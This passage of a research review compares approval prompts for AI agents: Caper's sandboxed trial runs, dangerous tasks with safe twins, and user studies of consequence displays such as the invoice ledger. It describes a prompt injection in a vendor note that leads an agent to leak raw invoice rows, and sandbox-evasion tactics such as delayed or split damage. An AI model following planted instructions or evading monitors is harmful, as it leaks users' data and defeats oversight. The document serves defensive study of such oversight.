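5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something safer.

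The third step matters because a raw record is far too long to be useful. In one set of tests, the median record was 62.5 kilobytes per command, compared with 0.9 kilobytes for the report. The trial run takes about half a second for an allowed command and a second and a half for a blocked one. The approver takes about three seconds to decide, with or without the effects report.

In one test, the agent proposed running `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and whose name suggests it checks which libraries are installed. The effects report showed that the script had read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and then tried to connect to the network. The approver blocked it because neither action belongs in such a check.

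### Dangerous tasks and their safe twins

Caper's developers also built a set of tasks close to the identical-text case, using 13 small projects from Zhong and colleagues' tests. In each, the user asks the agent to do a routine job by running a tool supplied with the project. The tool only does the job in the safe version, but in the dangerous version it also deletes or overwrites a file that the request didn't mention. The request, the command and all the other files are the same in both versions.

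The developers hid the harm in four ways: in a readable script, behind a Makefile, behind a chain of scripts, and in a compiled program. This produced 102 dangerous tasks and 102 twins. Two language models given the tool's complete code and a full list of file changes classified the tasks correctly in all 1,224 attempts.

Automatic reviewers that work from text had no such facts:

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks in which it blocked the harmful command | Safe twins in which it blocked the matching command |
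|---|---|---|
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code's automatic mode | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% |

For the first five, H and F are equal or differ by a single task, as the derivation predicts. Leniency doesn't explain all of these results, since TS-Guard blocked at least one command in 87% of the tasks, but rarely the one that did the damage. Caper's figures correspond to a d′ of about 3.3. This value is rough because in about 8% of the dangerous tasks Caper didn't block the harmful command but no harm occurred, presumably because the agent never ran it.

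The developers then changed what the approver could see but kept the same model. With no reviewer, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, meaning that the protected file was lost by the end of the task. This measure differs from an unsafe approval rate because the agent sometimes avoided the damage by itself.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
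|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

When the approver saw only the command, it judged by how the command looked. It blocked all 50 twins that ran a script or compiled program directly, as `./run.sh` or `./tool`, but only 3 of the 52 that used `make go`. Showing it the full dialogue (the request, the earlier steps and their output) reduced the harm but led to more wrong blocks. The dialogue can also contain the tool's code, if the agent printed it earlier, so the twins no longer always looked identical to the approver.

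A language model predicted each command's effects by reading the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep. A diligent human reviewer would do roughly the same. With these predictions, the approver prevented nearly all the harm but still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. *Shall We Approve?* attributes this to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. Compiled programs account for some of these blocks, because the predicting model couldn't read them and the approver blocked every compiled twin. But the approver also blocked 46% of the twins whose tool was a single readable script.

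The advantage of observed effects was that the approver could confidently allow harmless commands, which removed almost all of the wrong blocks. Observed effects did not clearly prevent more harm than predictions did, because 7.8% and 3.9% represent only eight and four tasks.

The approver in all of these tests was a language model, so the experiment measures what judgments the information makes possible, not how well people would use it.

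Two further results show that the content of the report and the skill of the approver both matter. When the developers removed the changed lines and left only the names and sizes of the files, the share of tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. The increase came entirely from tools that overwrote a file, because a list of files makes a deletion obvious, but "modified `src/app.js`" could mean a correction or the loss of the whole program. When a weaker language model was the approver, seeing the observed effects cut its wrong blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but it still allowed damaging commands, and harm did not fall (it went from 25.5% to 33.3%).

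These tasks also make the last step of the decision easy. The hidden harm was always damage to a file unrelated to the request, which probably explains why the approver did so well without seeing the request. SABER, a more varied set of 682 tasks, includes leaked passwords and weakened security settings as well as deletions, and the harm is not always hidden. On SABER, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm with no reviewer, 14.8% to 18.8% with the five reviewers that work from text, and 6.7% with Caper, so reading the text helped somewhat. Caper's caution also reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without a reviewer to 48.6%.

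The developers also tested YoloFS on the twin tasks, and 35.3% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. Nearly all of the harm came from the 36 tasks in which the agent never reversed anything. This is a harsh test because it counts the changes as they stood before the user's final review, which YoloFS depends on to catch whatever the agent accepts.

### Effects that a trial run misses

Restoring a snapshot brings back files, but it can't recall an email, reverse a payment or restore a record on someone else's server. Caper therefore keeps the network off and reports each attempted connection. The approver learns which address a program tried to reach, but not what would have happened if it had connected. A program that downloads instructions and then follows them may stop when the download fails, so its later steps never appear in the report. Horowitz and Heer likewise contain only changes to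 files and leave network activity and effects on other programs to future work. Caper reviews only shell commands, so emails sent or travel booked through an agent's other tools get no trial run.

A program may also behave differently the next time it runs, because it may depend on the date, on chance or on files that have since changed. The approver judges a run that has already happened, and Caper keeps the result of that same run, so this doesn't affect the decision. But it is risky to allow a command from then on because one run was harmless. Previewing a command with `try -n` and then running it again for real carries the same risk.

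Deliberate attackers could exploit both gaps. A malicious program might detect that it is in a sandbox and do nothing there, delay its damage, or spread it over several commands that each look harmless. Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` for accidents and everyday mistakes, and explicitly excluded programs that evade it. Neither set of tasks used to test Caper includes an attacker who adapts to it, so its low rates of harm apply to programs that hide what they do from a reader but behave the same whether or not they are monitored.

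## Experiments in other fields that show effects instead of rules or code

Caper made far fewer mistakes when it could see what a command had done, but its approver was a language model. Few studies have tested whether people who approve an agent's actions gain as much (the next section covers those). Researchers have made similar comparisons for file permissions, program code, phone apps and privacy policies. None of the participants approved a tool call, so this evidence is indirect, but it shows how much a display of effects can help people and some of the ways such a display can fail.

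### Why the display should matter

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gaps between a person and a computer system. The gulf of evaluation is the work of figuring out what the person wants to know from what the system displays, such as whether it is now in the state they intended. The gulf of execution is the work of translating what they want to do into actions the system offers. A raw command leaves a wide gulf of evaluation, because the programmer wants to know which files will be deleted and the prompt shows only `find`, a dot and some options.

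*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) divides a person's grasp of a changing situation into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot may see an altitude reading, understand that the aircraft is below its planned path, and foresee that it will reach the ground short of the runway. A raw command gives a reviewer only the elements to perceive, leaving them to work out the projection that a list of the files it will delete would provide.

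Both accounts predict that showing effects should help, because it removes work that people sometimes get wrong. Neither predicts by how much.

### Who can open which file

Windows XP, an operating system from 2001, controlled access to files through rules. Each rule specified a person or group, a file or folder, an action such as reading or writing, and whether to allow or deny it. To tell whether someone could open a file, a user had to find all the rules that applied and work out which took precedence.

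*Expandable Grids*, a project page from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, describes a user called Wesley who can write to a certain file because he belongs to a group called ProjectF. The permissions window for Wesley lists the group's rules separately and suggests that he can read the file but not write to it. Many participants in the project's user studies misread this case.

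*Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) tested a grid with files down the side and people along the top. Each cell holds four small squares, for reading, writing, executing and deleting. The computer combines all the rules and colors each square green if the person can do that action or red if they can't. For a folder or a group, a square is yellow if access differs among the files or people in it.

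Thirty-six people took part, all engineering undergraduates according to the course slides in Endert (2009), *Visualization*. Those with the grid did much better overall than those with the Windows rule list. *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009) gives 18 comparisons of accuracy. In the one with the largest gap, everyone with the grid completed the task correctly, compared with 6% of those with the rule list. In three others, people with the rule list were more accurate.

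Bauer points out that this experiment changed both the display and the way conflicts between rules were settled. With the grid, the most recent rule took precedence. That change could account for some or all of the improvement.

### Separating the display from the rules

The team therefore ran a second experiment, reported in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009). In it, 54 technical students managed a music department's file server, which had about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. Eighteen students used the Windows rule list, 18 used the grid with the ordinary Windows logic, and 18 used the grid with a new logic. All of them had about ten minutes of training.

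The two kinds of logic differ mainly in how they treat exceptions. If one rule allows Jana to open a file and another denies access to a group she belongs to, Windows applies the denial. The new logic applies the more specific rule, which is Jana's own, so she can open the file.

The researchers reported six tasks in detail, each built around such a conflict. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of people, out of 18 in each column:

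| Task | Rule list, Windows logic | Grid, Windows logic | Grid, new logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles joins a group that is denied some files, but must keep his access | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Kent: the same conflict, but he must lose his access | 14 | 16 | 9 |
| Lance leaves a group and must not be able to open anything in a folder | 0 | 7 | 17 |
| Adria: the same conflict, but she must have access | 7 | 15 | 11 |
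| Jana must get access that a group's rule denies her | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Pablo: the same conflict as Jana's | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| All six tasks, out of 108 attempts | 36 (33.3%) | 45 (41.7%) | 76 (70.4%) |

Showing effects improved the overall totals only a little. The grid alone raised accuracy by about eight percentage points, and the change of logic added nearly 29 more. A difference of 45 against 36 would arise by chance about one time in five, if every attempt counts as independent.

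The individual tasks tell a more useful story. Lance's is the closest to a hidden effect. A rule denied him the whole folder, but another rule allowed one of his remaining groups to read a single file in it, `gradebook.xls`, and Windows gives priority to the rule about the narrower location. Once Lance had left the other group, he could open the gradebook, which the instructions never mentioned. None of the 18 people with the rule list dealt with this. With the grid, where the file had a green square in Lance's column, seven did. (With the new logic, Lance lost access automatically.)

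Adria's task reversed the goal, so participants wanted the access that Windows granted. With the grid, the number correct again rose, from 7 to 15. A display that only made people more inclined to deny access would have improved results on Lance's task and worsened them on Adria's. Since both improved, the grid seems to have increased people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell whether the outcome was the one they wanted, rather than only shifting their criterion for denying access.

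The new logic had a different effect with Charles and Kent. Correct answers rose from 1 to 10 where the goal was to keep access and fell from 16 to 9 where the goal was to remove it, largely because the new logic changed the outcome people got if they did nothing.

The grid did worse than the rule list on Jana's and Pablo's tasks. Under Windows logic, only 2 of 18 people using the grid gave Jana access, compared with 8 using the rule list. The obvious way to turn the grid's red squares green was to click on them, but that only added a rule for Jana, which the group's denial overrode, so the squares stayed red. The remedy was to change the group's rule or take Jana out of the group, and either could affect more than this one file. People could see that the outcome was wrong and still not know how to fix it, so the gulf of evaluation was narrow but the gulf of execution was wide. The rule list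 may also have helped because it displays the rule that has to change.

Many people with the rule list made the same attempt, adding a rule for Jana, and it also failed. Reeder and colleagues observed that many of them then assumed they had finished, because the window showed their new rule while the actual result was three clicks away. The other group's display made the failure obvious.

*More than skin deep* (2011), the later conference paper on this experiment, concludes that an interface cannot correct some effects of a system's underlying logic. This is a serious limit for someone setting permissions, but it applies less to an approval prompt, where the reviewer only has to recognise a bad outcome and say no. The totals therefore probably understate how much the grid helped people's judgement. This remains uncertain because the researchers scored the finished permissions and did not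 measure whether people noticed problems they failed to solve.

### Judging code by what it returns

Another way to show what a program does is to give it an input and look at the output. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) introduces TiCoder, a tool that does this before a programmer sees any code. A language model writes several candidate programs and some test examples, and the tool asks the programmer whether an example is right. One request was for a function that returns true if a text consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. The tool might ask whether `Hello_world` should return true. If the programmer says no, the tool discards every candidate that returns true for that text.

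Many examples give the same result for every candidate, so they can't help narrow the candidates down. TiCoder scores each example by counting the candidates that pass and the candidates that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. If two of five candidates pass and three fail, the score is 2/3, and if all five pass, it is 0. The user judges the example with the highest score, since either answer will eliminate a good share of the candidates.

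Fifteen programmers tried three versions, each on a different small Python task. Each task had five candidate programs: four buggy ones written by a language model and a correct one from the problem collection that the task came from. The plain version showed all five. In another version, people first judged whether the stated outputs in two examples were right. In the last, they saw only the inputs and had to supply the outputs themselves. In all three versions, they then said which of the remaining candidates, if any, was correct.

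| | Code only | Judge the stated output | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Self-reported workload, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. Both versions with examples felt much less demanding.

This is one of the largest gains from showing effects in any of these experiments, but the number of programs to choose from also changed. People who judged the examples correctly had three or four candidates left, while the others had five. A random guess is right 20% of the time with five candidates and 25% to 33% of the time with three or four. The shorter list could explain some of the improvement, particularly if the discarded programs were the most convincing ones, but probably not all 44 points.

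People in the code-only version could also run the code. Three of them chose wrongly on the underscore task. One had run nothing, and the other two had written their own tests, none of which exposed the bug. They lacked an input on which the right program and the wrong ones behave differently. TiCoder gave its users such inputs, and for this experiment the researchers had checked that the examples would catch one or two of the wrong candidates.

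In one task, recognising a correct result was easier than producing one. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 correctly accepted it. When others saw the same list without an answer, half said 0 and half said 3, apparently because they looked for the first gap between the numbers and forgot to count from 0. Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it.

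They did reject some wrong proposals, so they were not simply agreeing with whatever the tool displayed. Both examples in the underscore task came with the wrong output, and everyone who saw `Hello_world` marked as true said it should fail. That error was easy to spot, though, because the capital letter plainly breaks the rule in the request.

If someone misjudged an example, the tool discarded every correct program, and the only correct answer left was that none of the remaining programs was right. Even when people judged both examples correctly, two or three wrong programs usually remained, because a program can be right on two inputs and wrong on others. People therefore still had to examine the code, run it or think of further cases.

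### An app's access, shown with the user's own data

People managing a file server or choosing a program are already trying to find the right answer. The permission screen on a phone is closer to an approval prompt, because it interrupts something the person wants to do. When Harbach (2014) studied this screen in *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures*, Android showed users a list of the permissions an app requested before they installed it, and many ignored the list.

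A survey in the same thesis suggests why abstract descriptions of risk have little effect. Harbach gave people five everyday online situations, such as banking and shopping, and asked them to list the risks and the consequences of each risk. They typically named seven of twenty possible risks. In 242 cases, the answer they rated as the most severe consequence was not a consequence. For example, people said that if someone hacked their account, their account would be hacked. Many people had evidently not considered what they personally could lose.

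Harbach's modified permission screen displayed private information from the user's own phone as an example of what the app could access. For instance, when an app requested access to pictures, the screen could show one of the user's pictures. Harbach tested the design in a laboratory and online, and found that people paid more attention to the screen and made more security-conscious decisions.

More cautious decisions are not necessarily more accurate. An honest photo editor and an app that steals photos both need access to pictures, so the installation screen would show the same picture for both. It shows what an app could do with its access, but not what it will do. Someone who refuses both apps has shifted their criterion without getting better at telling them apart. The personal example could improve sensitivity in a narrower set of cases, where the access doesn't fit the app's purpose.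 Someone who sees their own text messages on the installation screen of a torch app has a good reason to stop, and might have skipped past the words "read SMS".

### Explaining the terms in plain language

Privacy policies state rules about what a company may do with data. Designers have often tried to make these rules easier to read without working out what they mean for a particular person, which is a weaker remedy than showing the effects.

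*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 293 parents of children aged three to eight. The parents imagined that their child wanted to use a learning app, read its privacy policy in one of six designs, and took a six-question quiz without looking back at the policy. Passing required five correct answers. Everyone received the full text and had to scroll to the end. Some designs highlighted the key statements, put short plain-language explanations beside them, or split the text into six pages with a minimum of five seconds on each. Another followed the plain text with seven illustrated slides, each answering one question in simple words.

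| Design | Passed the first quiz | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 8 of 46 (17.4%) | 17.4% |
| Highlighting | 9 of 47 (19.1%) | 19.1% |
| Highlighting and explanations | 10 of 48 (20.8%) | 40.8% |
| Highlighting, timed pages | 15 of 49 (30.6%) | 24.5% |
| Highlighting and explanations, timed pages | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 43.6% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 31.2% |

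After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the designs did reliably better than plain text. The slides look promising, but parents who saw them had met the key terms twice, so repetition may explain the difference. The plain-language explanations did nothing measurable for the first quiz. They made almost no difference on a single page, and on timed pages the group that had them did worse than the group without. (The burden figures for the explanations and the slides also reflect the fact that parents in those groups who failed had to review the material and take the quiz again.)

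Highlighting is the most telling failure, because the highlighted text contained everything needed to answer the quiz. Inattention was clearly part of the problem, since the median parent spent ten seconds on the plain policy. Of the parents who saw that policy, 17% passed the quiz, yet more than 80% agreed afterwards that they understood the app's privacy terms.

A second look helped somewhat. In the three designs that required parents to try again after failing, 75 of 113 improved their score, but only 29 reached the pass mark. They knew which questions they had got wrong, so they knew where to look.

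In the other three designs, parents could consent whatever their score. Of those who had failed the quiz, 97.3% consented, compared with 96.9% of those who had passed, so the quiz score was unrelated to the decision that followed. Before deciding, parents saw the correct answers to the questions they had got wrong, and some may have learned the terms then and found them acceptable. The result therefore isn't proof that parents agree to things they don't understand. The experiment also used only one policy, with no harmful version for comparison, so it can't measure whether understanding helps people refuse the right things.

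*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, an older study with more people, found similar limits. It gave 749 internet users the policies of six companies in one of three formats: ordinary prose, a "layered" policy with a standard short form on top of the full text, and a standardised report in brief bullet points. People could not reliably understand the companies' practices in any format. The layered format made people faster but less accurate. The bullet points improved accuracy on the harder questions, but policies with better readability scores did not produce better answers.

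Making a consequence sound more serious may not make up for this. *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* (Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes, 2025) covers 97 publications on how to explain security to users. It cites an experiment on phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords, where how severe people thought the consequences were did not predict what they did. The researchers who ran that experiment recommended improving people's intuitive understanding of the attack instead of only warning them about it. However, Carreira and colleagues also conclude from the wider literature that good messages emphasise how severe a threat is. They add that users want technical detail before they believe a message but struggle with the jargon it brings, a difficulty that applies directly to commands.

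### What the successful displays did differently

The grid combined every rule that applied to Lance and the gradebook, in the right order, and showed the result as one green square. Each TiCoder example came from running a program, so in both cases users didn't have to work out the result themselves. The explanations in the consent experiment only restated a rule in simpler words, and parents still had to work out what it would mean for their child. Similarly, "Deletes old build files" is a readable restatement of `make clean`, while "Deletes `src/` and `.git/`" gives the command's result in this project.

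Working out the effects is not enough when there are too many to look at. A server with 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders has 250,000 combinations, each with several kinds of access. The grid collapses groups and folders into single entries, marks mixed access in yellow, and lets users search for a particular person or file. TiCoder selects the few inputs on which the candidate programs disagree. Both rely on conditions that an approval prompt may not meet. The students using the grid knew from their instructions which person and folder to check, and TiCoder had several programs to compare. An agent usually proposes one command, and the damage may be to a file that nobody thought to check.

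The people in the successful experiments also knew exactly what they wanted. The instructions said that Lance must not open any file in the folder, and the programmers could ask about anything unclear in the task. A precise goal makes it much easier to recognise a wrong effect, and users of agents often have only a rough goal.

The effect of motivation is harder to separate from the effect of the display. The students' and programmers' whole task was to find the right answer, whereas the parents had to get past the policy to reach an app. No experiment here gave the same people, with the same motivation, both a restatement in plain words and a worked-out effect, so part of the apparent advantage of showing effects may come from having participants who were trying. Harbach's permission screen is the best evidence that motivation doesn't explain everything, because showing people something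 of their own got them to pay attention to a screen they normally skip.

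## Approval prompts that state the consequence

Hossain and colleagues studied 80 volunteers who, unlike the people in those experiments, had an agent waiting for their answer. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 actions that the agent proposed, for 960 decisions in all. They saw the requests in one of four displays, ranging from an ordinary short prompt to one that stated the action's combined consequence. This is the closest anyone has come to directly testing whether people judge an agent's action better by its consequence. However, the actions involved email, shared documents and purchasing, so nobody had to read a shell command.

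### Summary totals only

In the study's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the company's external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a note from a vendor in which an attacker has planted instructions. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

Nothing in the request itself looks wrong, but sending the file would give the auditor the rows that the user wanted to keep back.

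Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier events or to the origin of the files involved. A local violation, such as a proposed transfer to a prohibited recipient, is evident from the tool call and its arguments. Highlighting the recipient would help a reviewer catch the prohibited transfer, but not the violation involving the invoices. An honest agent could also send the auditor a file called `report.csv` containing only the totals, and the two tool calls would be identical, just as the command `make clean` reads the same in two different projects.

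### The four displays

| Display | What the reviewer saw |
|---|---|
| Short description | A brief description of the action, as in a conventional approval prompt |
| Exact arguments | The description and the exact arguments of the tool call |
| Time-ordered log | The exact arguments, the user's original instructions and a full record of events in order |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, with the relevant events linked and a statement of their combined consequence |

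The ledger's full name is the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Its design follows four principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The screen opens with the original restriction, word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
2. Bind the review to the exact action. The screen shows the tool, file and recipient that a separate recorder observed, not the agent's own description of them. If the arguments change after the review, the system checks again.
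3. Compose the consequence. One statement, directly above the approve and deny buttons, combines the pending action with the history that matters. For the invoices, it begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the action would send this file to the approved auditor.
4. Keep every claim checkable. The screen highlights the events behind the statement, and the reviewer can open them. If evidence is missing, the screen shows the gap.

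The statement never calls the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with "summary totals only" and decide.

To write such a statement, the system has to know where each file came from. When an agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the ledger's tracker carries over the ancestry L of every input:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

`report.csv` therefore keeps its link to the raw rows even if the agent renames it or copies it into another file. The rule is deliberately cautious, because it doesn't assume that the agent copied every input. Ancestry alone can't settle the invoice case, because a file that really contains only totals also descends from the raw rows. The system must also record whether the agent copied the rows or added them up.

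In the study, the statements were always correct. The monitor that would supply them in practice sometimes misses violations.

### Fewer unsafe approvals

Each participant had two practice trials and then judged six harmless and six malicious requests, from tasks of up to 12 steps. Hossain and colleagues' counts for each type imply that four of the six malicious requests were cumulative violations and two were local. Each display had 20 participants, who together made 120 decisions on malicious requests and 120 on harmless ones.

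| | Short description | Exact arguments | Time-ordered log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approvals | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Legitimate approvals | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
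| Self-reported workload, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | .210 | .187 | .164 | .143 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Criterion c | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Hossain and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c. The last two rows come from putting their pooled counts into the standard formulas. With the ledger, for example, people denied 91 of 120 malicious requests and 17 of 120 harmless ones, so H is 0.758, F is 0.142, and d′ is 0.70 + 1.07 = 1.77. This treats all the decisions for a display as if they came from one reviewer, although each person made twelve of them.

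With each richer display, people were better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones (d′ rose) and leaned less towards approving (c fell). Part of the fall in c follows from the rise in d′, because c measures people's threshold for denying a request relative to the midpoint between malicious and harmless requests. If a display makes malicious requests look more suspicious and people keep the same threshold, the midpoint moves up and c falls. Between the short description and the ledger, this effect accounts for 0.26 of the 0.57 fall in c. The other 0.31 reflects a lower threshold for denying requests, which also led people to deny more harmless ones (17 with the ledger, compared with 10 with the short description).

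Greater strictness explains less than half of the drop in unsafe approvals. If people with the short description had become strict enough to deny 17 harmless requests as well, but no better at recognising danger (a d′ of 1.26), they would have approved about 43% of the malicious requests instead of 55%. People with the ledger approved 24%. By this estimate, strictness accounts for about 12 points of the 31-point drop and better recognition for about 19.

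These estimates come from small groups. If all 960 decisions were independent, a rough 95% interval for the ledger's gain in d′ over the short description would run from about zero to 1.1. The true uncertainty is larger because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

### How much the consequence statement added

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the short description, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so only the second difference measures the effect of assembling them.

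Hossain and colleagues estimated that second difference with a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and between scenarios, and for task type, task length and trial order. The adjusted difference in unsafe approvals was −7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range, which includes no difference and a small increase. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, the probability that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals at all is about 90%, which is encouraging but far from settled. By the same rough arithmetic, a study would need about 90 people per display, instead of 20, to have an 80% chance of clearly detecting a difference of this size.

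The ledger's effect on legitimate approvals is just as uncertain. The adjusted difference was −1.7 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 7.5, so the ledger may not have reduced them at all, or it may have led people to refuse a good deal of useful work.

If the ledger works by saving people the effort of connecting events, it should help most when there is most to connect. The results by type of violation only partly fit that explanation:

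| Type of malicious request | Approved with the log | Approved with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Local violations | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative violations | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Any violation in a 12-step task | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violations that depend on several linked steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

(The groups overlap, so the rows don't add up to the totals.)

The ledger did better in the longest tasks, where a log takes the most work to read. But the improvement was about as large for local violations (7.5 points), which a reviewer can spot without any history, as for cumulative ones (8.8 points). There was no improvement for violations that run through several linked steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed for these, and propose a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. They may be right, but people with the log also approved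 these violations less often (23%) than cumulative violations in general (36%), which left less room for improvement. Chance could also explain the pattern, since each group had only 30 decisions.

The ledger differs from the log in more than its consequence statement. It also highlights the relevant events, puts the pending action on a separate card and links the events to it. Any of these could have helped, including with local violations. Because the study compares two whole screens, its results don't show whether the consequence statement caused the difference.

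The larger gain came from giving people more facts, but it's also unclear which facts they needed, because the log added the user's original instructions and the history of events at the same time. The instructions may have helped these volunteers more than they would help a real user, who wrote them and may still remember them.

The comparison between the exact arguments and the ledger is the most relevant to choosing between raw text and consequences. Unsafe approvals fell from 43.3% with the exact arguments to 24.2% with the ledger, and legitimate approvals fell from 90.0% to 85.8%. But the people with the ledger also had the instructions and the history. A short approval prompt would most likely contain a consequence statement without the log behind it, and no group saw that.

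Seeing effects helped the automatic reviewer in *Shall We Approve?* much more than the ledger's statement helped people, but the reviewer's effects report contained new facts. The ledger's statement only rearranged facts that people with the log already had, so its smaller benefit is unsurprising.

### Time, effort and confidence

The ledger's clearest advantage over the log was speed. The median decision took 5.4 seconds less, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. Decisions with the ledger still took twice as long as those with the short description, and people found them considerably more demanding. A programmer who answers a hundred prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them with the ledger and 27 with the short description. The volunteers had nothing else to do during their sessions of about 20 minutes, and people busy with other work may not read as much for each request.

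Comprehension was five points higher with the ledger than with the log, but here too the interval (−4.1 to 14.8) includes zero.

Hossain and colleagues also report that people's confidence was better calibrated with the ledger, as measured by the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome of each decision, which is 1 if the person was right and 0 if they were wrong. Someone who always said 50% would score .25.

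But the score also improves when people are right more often. If everyone had stated their group's average accuracy as their confidence in every decision, the scores for the four displays would have been about .216, .196, .174 and .155, close to the actual ones. Nearly all of the improvement from .164 to .143 could therefore come from better decisions, with no change in how well people knew when they were wrong.

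That leaves open whether people with the ledger felt surer about the 29 malicious requests they approved. An experiment on a related task suggests they might have. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered a question correctly. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy barely changed (0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). They were checking finished answers, not approving actions, and the group was even smaller than those in the ledger study. Still, both designs organise an agent's record around what the user asked for, and both made people faster without clearly making them more accurate.

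### The volunteers and their requests

The participants came from social media communities, were unpaid and knew that their job was to review requests. Hossain and colleagues say that they assigned participants to the displays, but don't say that they did so at random. With 20 people in each group, a few more careful people in the ledger group could make the ledger look more effective than it is. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and they describe it as exploratory.

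Half of the requests were malicious, so reviewers had good reason to stay alert and to accept denying 14% of the harmless ones. Reviewers who almost never see a malicious request may not stay alert or accept that many mistaken denials.

The study also can't show whether people checked the consequence statements or simply believed them, because every statement was true and either habit would have led to good decisions. Hossain and colleagues say a follow-up study needs to test deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

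### Other experiments that change what people see

Several other experiments from 2026 vary the display or the choices people are given, but none changes how the prompt describes the consequence and then measures approvals of both unsafe and legitimate actions.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest experiment, with 16 people. It compared ordinary prompts, which offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow", with prompts that offered permissions of limited scope. For an email with an attachment, the new prompts let people limit which files the agent could attach and who could receive them. Four of the six tasks included actions that went too far. In one, the agent sent a project update to a client as asked and then emailed confidential revenue figures to two outsiders. People gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with the new prompts and in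 13.3% with the ordinary ones, where such permission covered everything the tool could do. They also rated their understanding of what they were authorising higher with the new prompts (a median of 5 out of 5, against 4). But the paper doesn't report how many of the excessive actions people approved. The ratings are weak evidence that people understood more, since the parents who failed the privacy quiz also thought they understood the policy.

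Another small experiment supports the idea that organisation matters even when the facts stay the same. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. The new and older displays covered the same categories of information, but the new one visually separated the different kinds of event. People answered 93% of the questions correctly with the new display, taking 90 seconds on average, and 80% with the older one, taking 145 seconds, though one person's score of 50% lowered the older display's accuracy. They knew roughly where to look for each fact, whereas a reviewer at an approval prompt has to notice that something is wrong before knowing what to look up.

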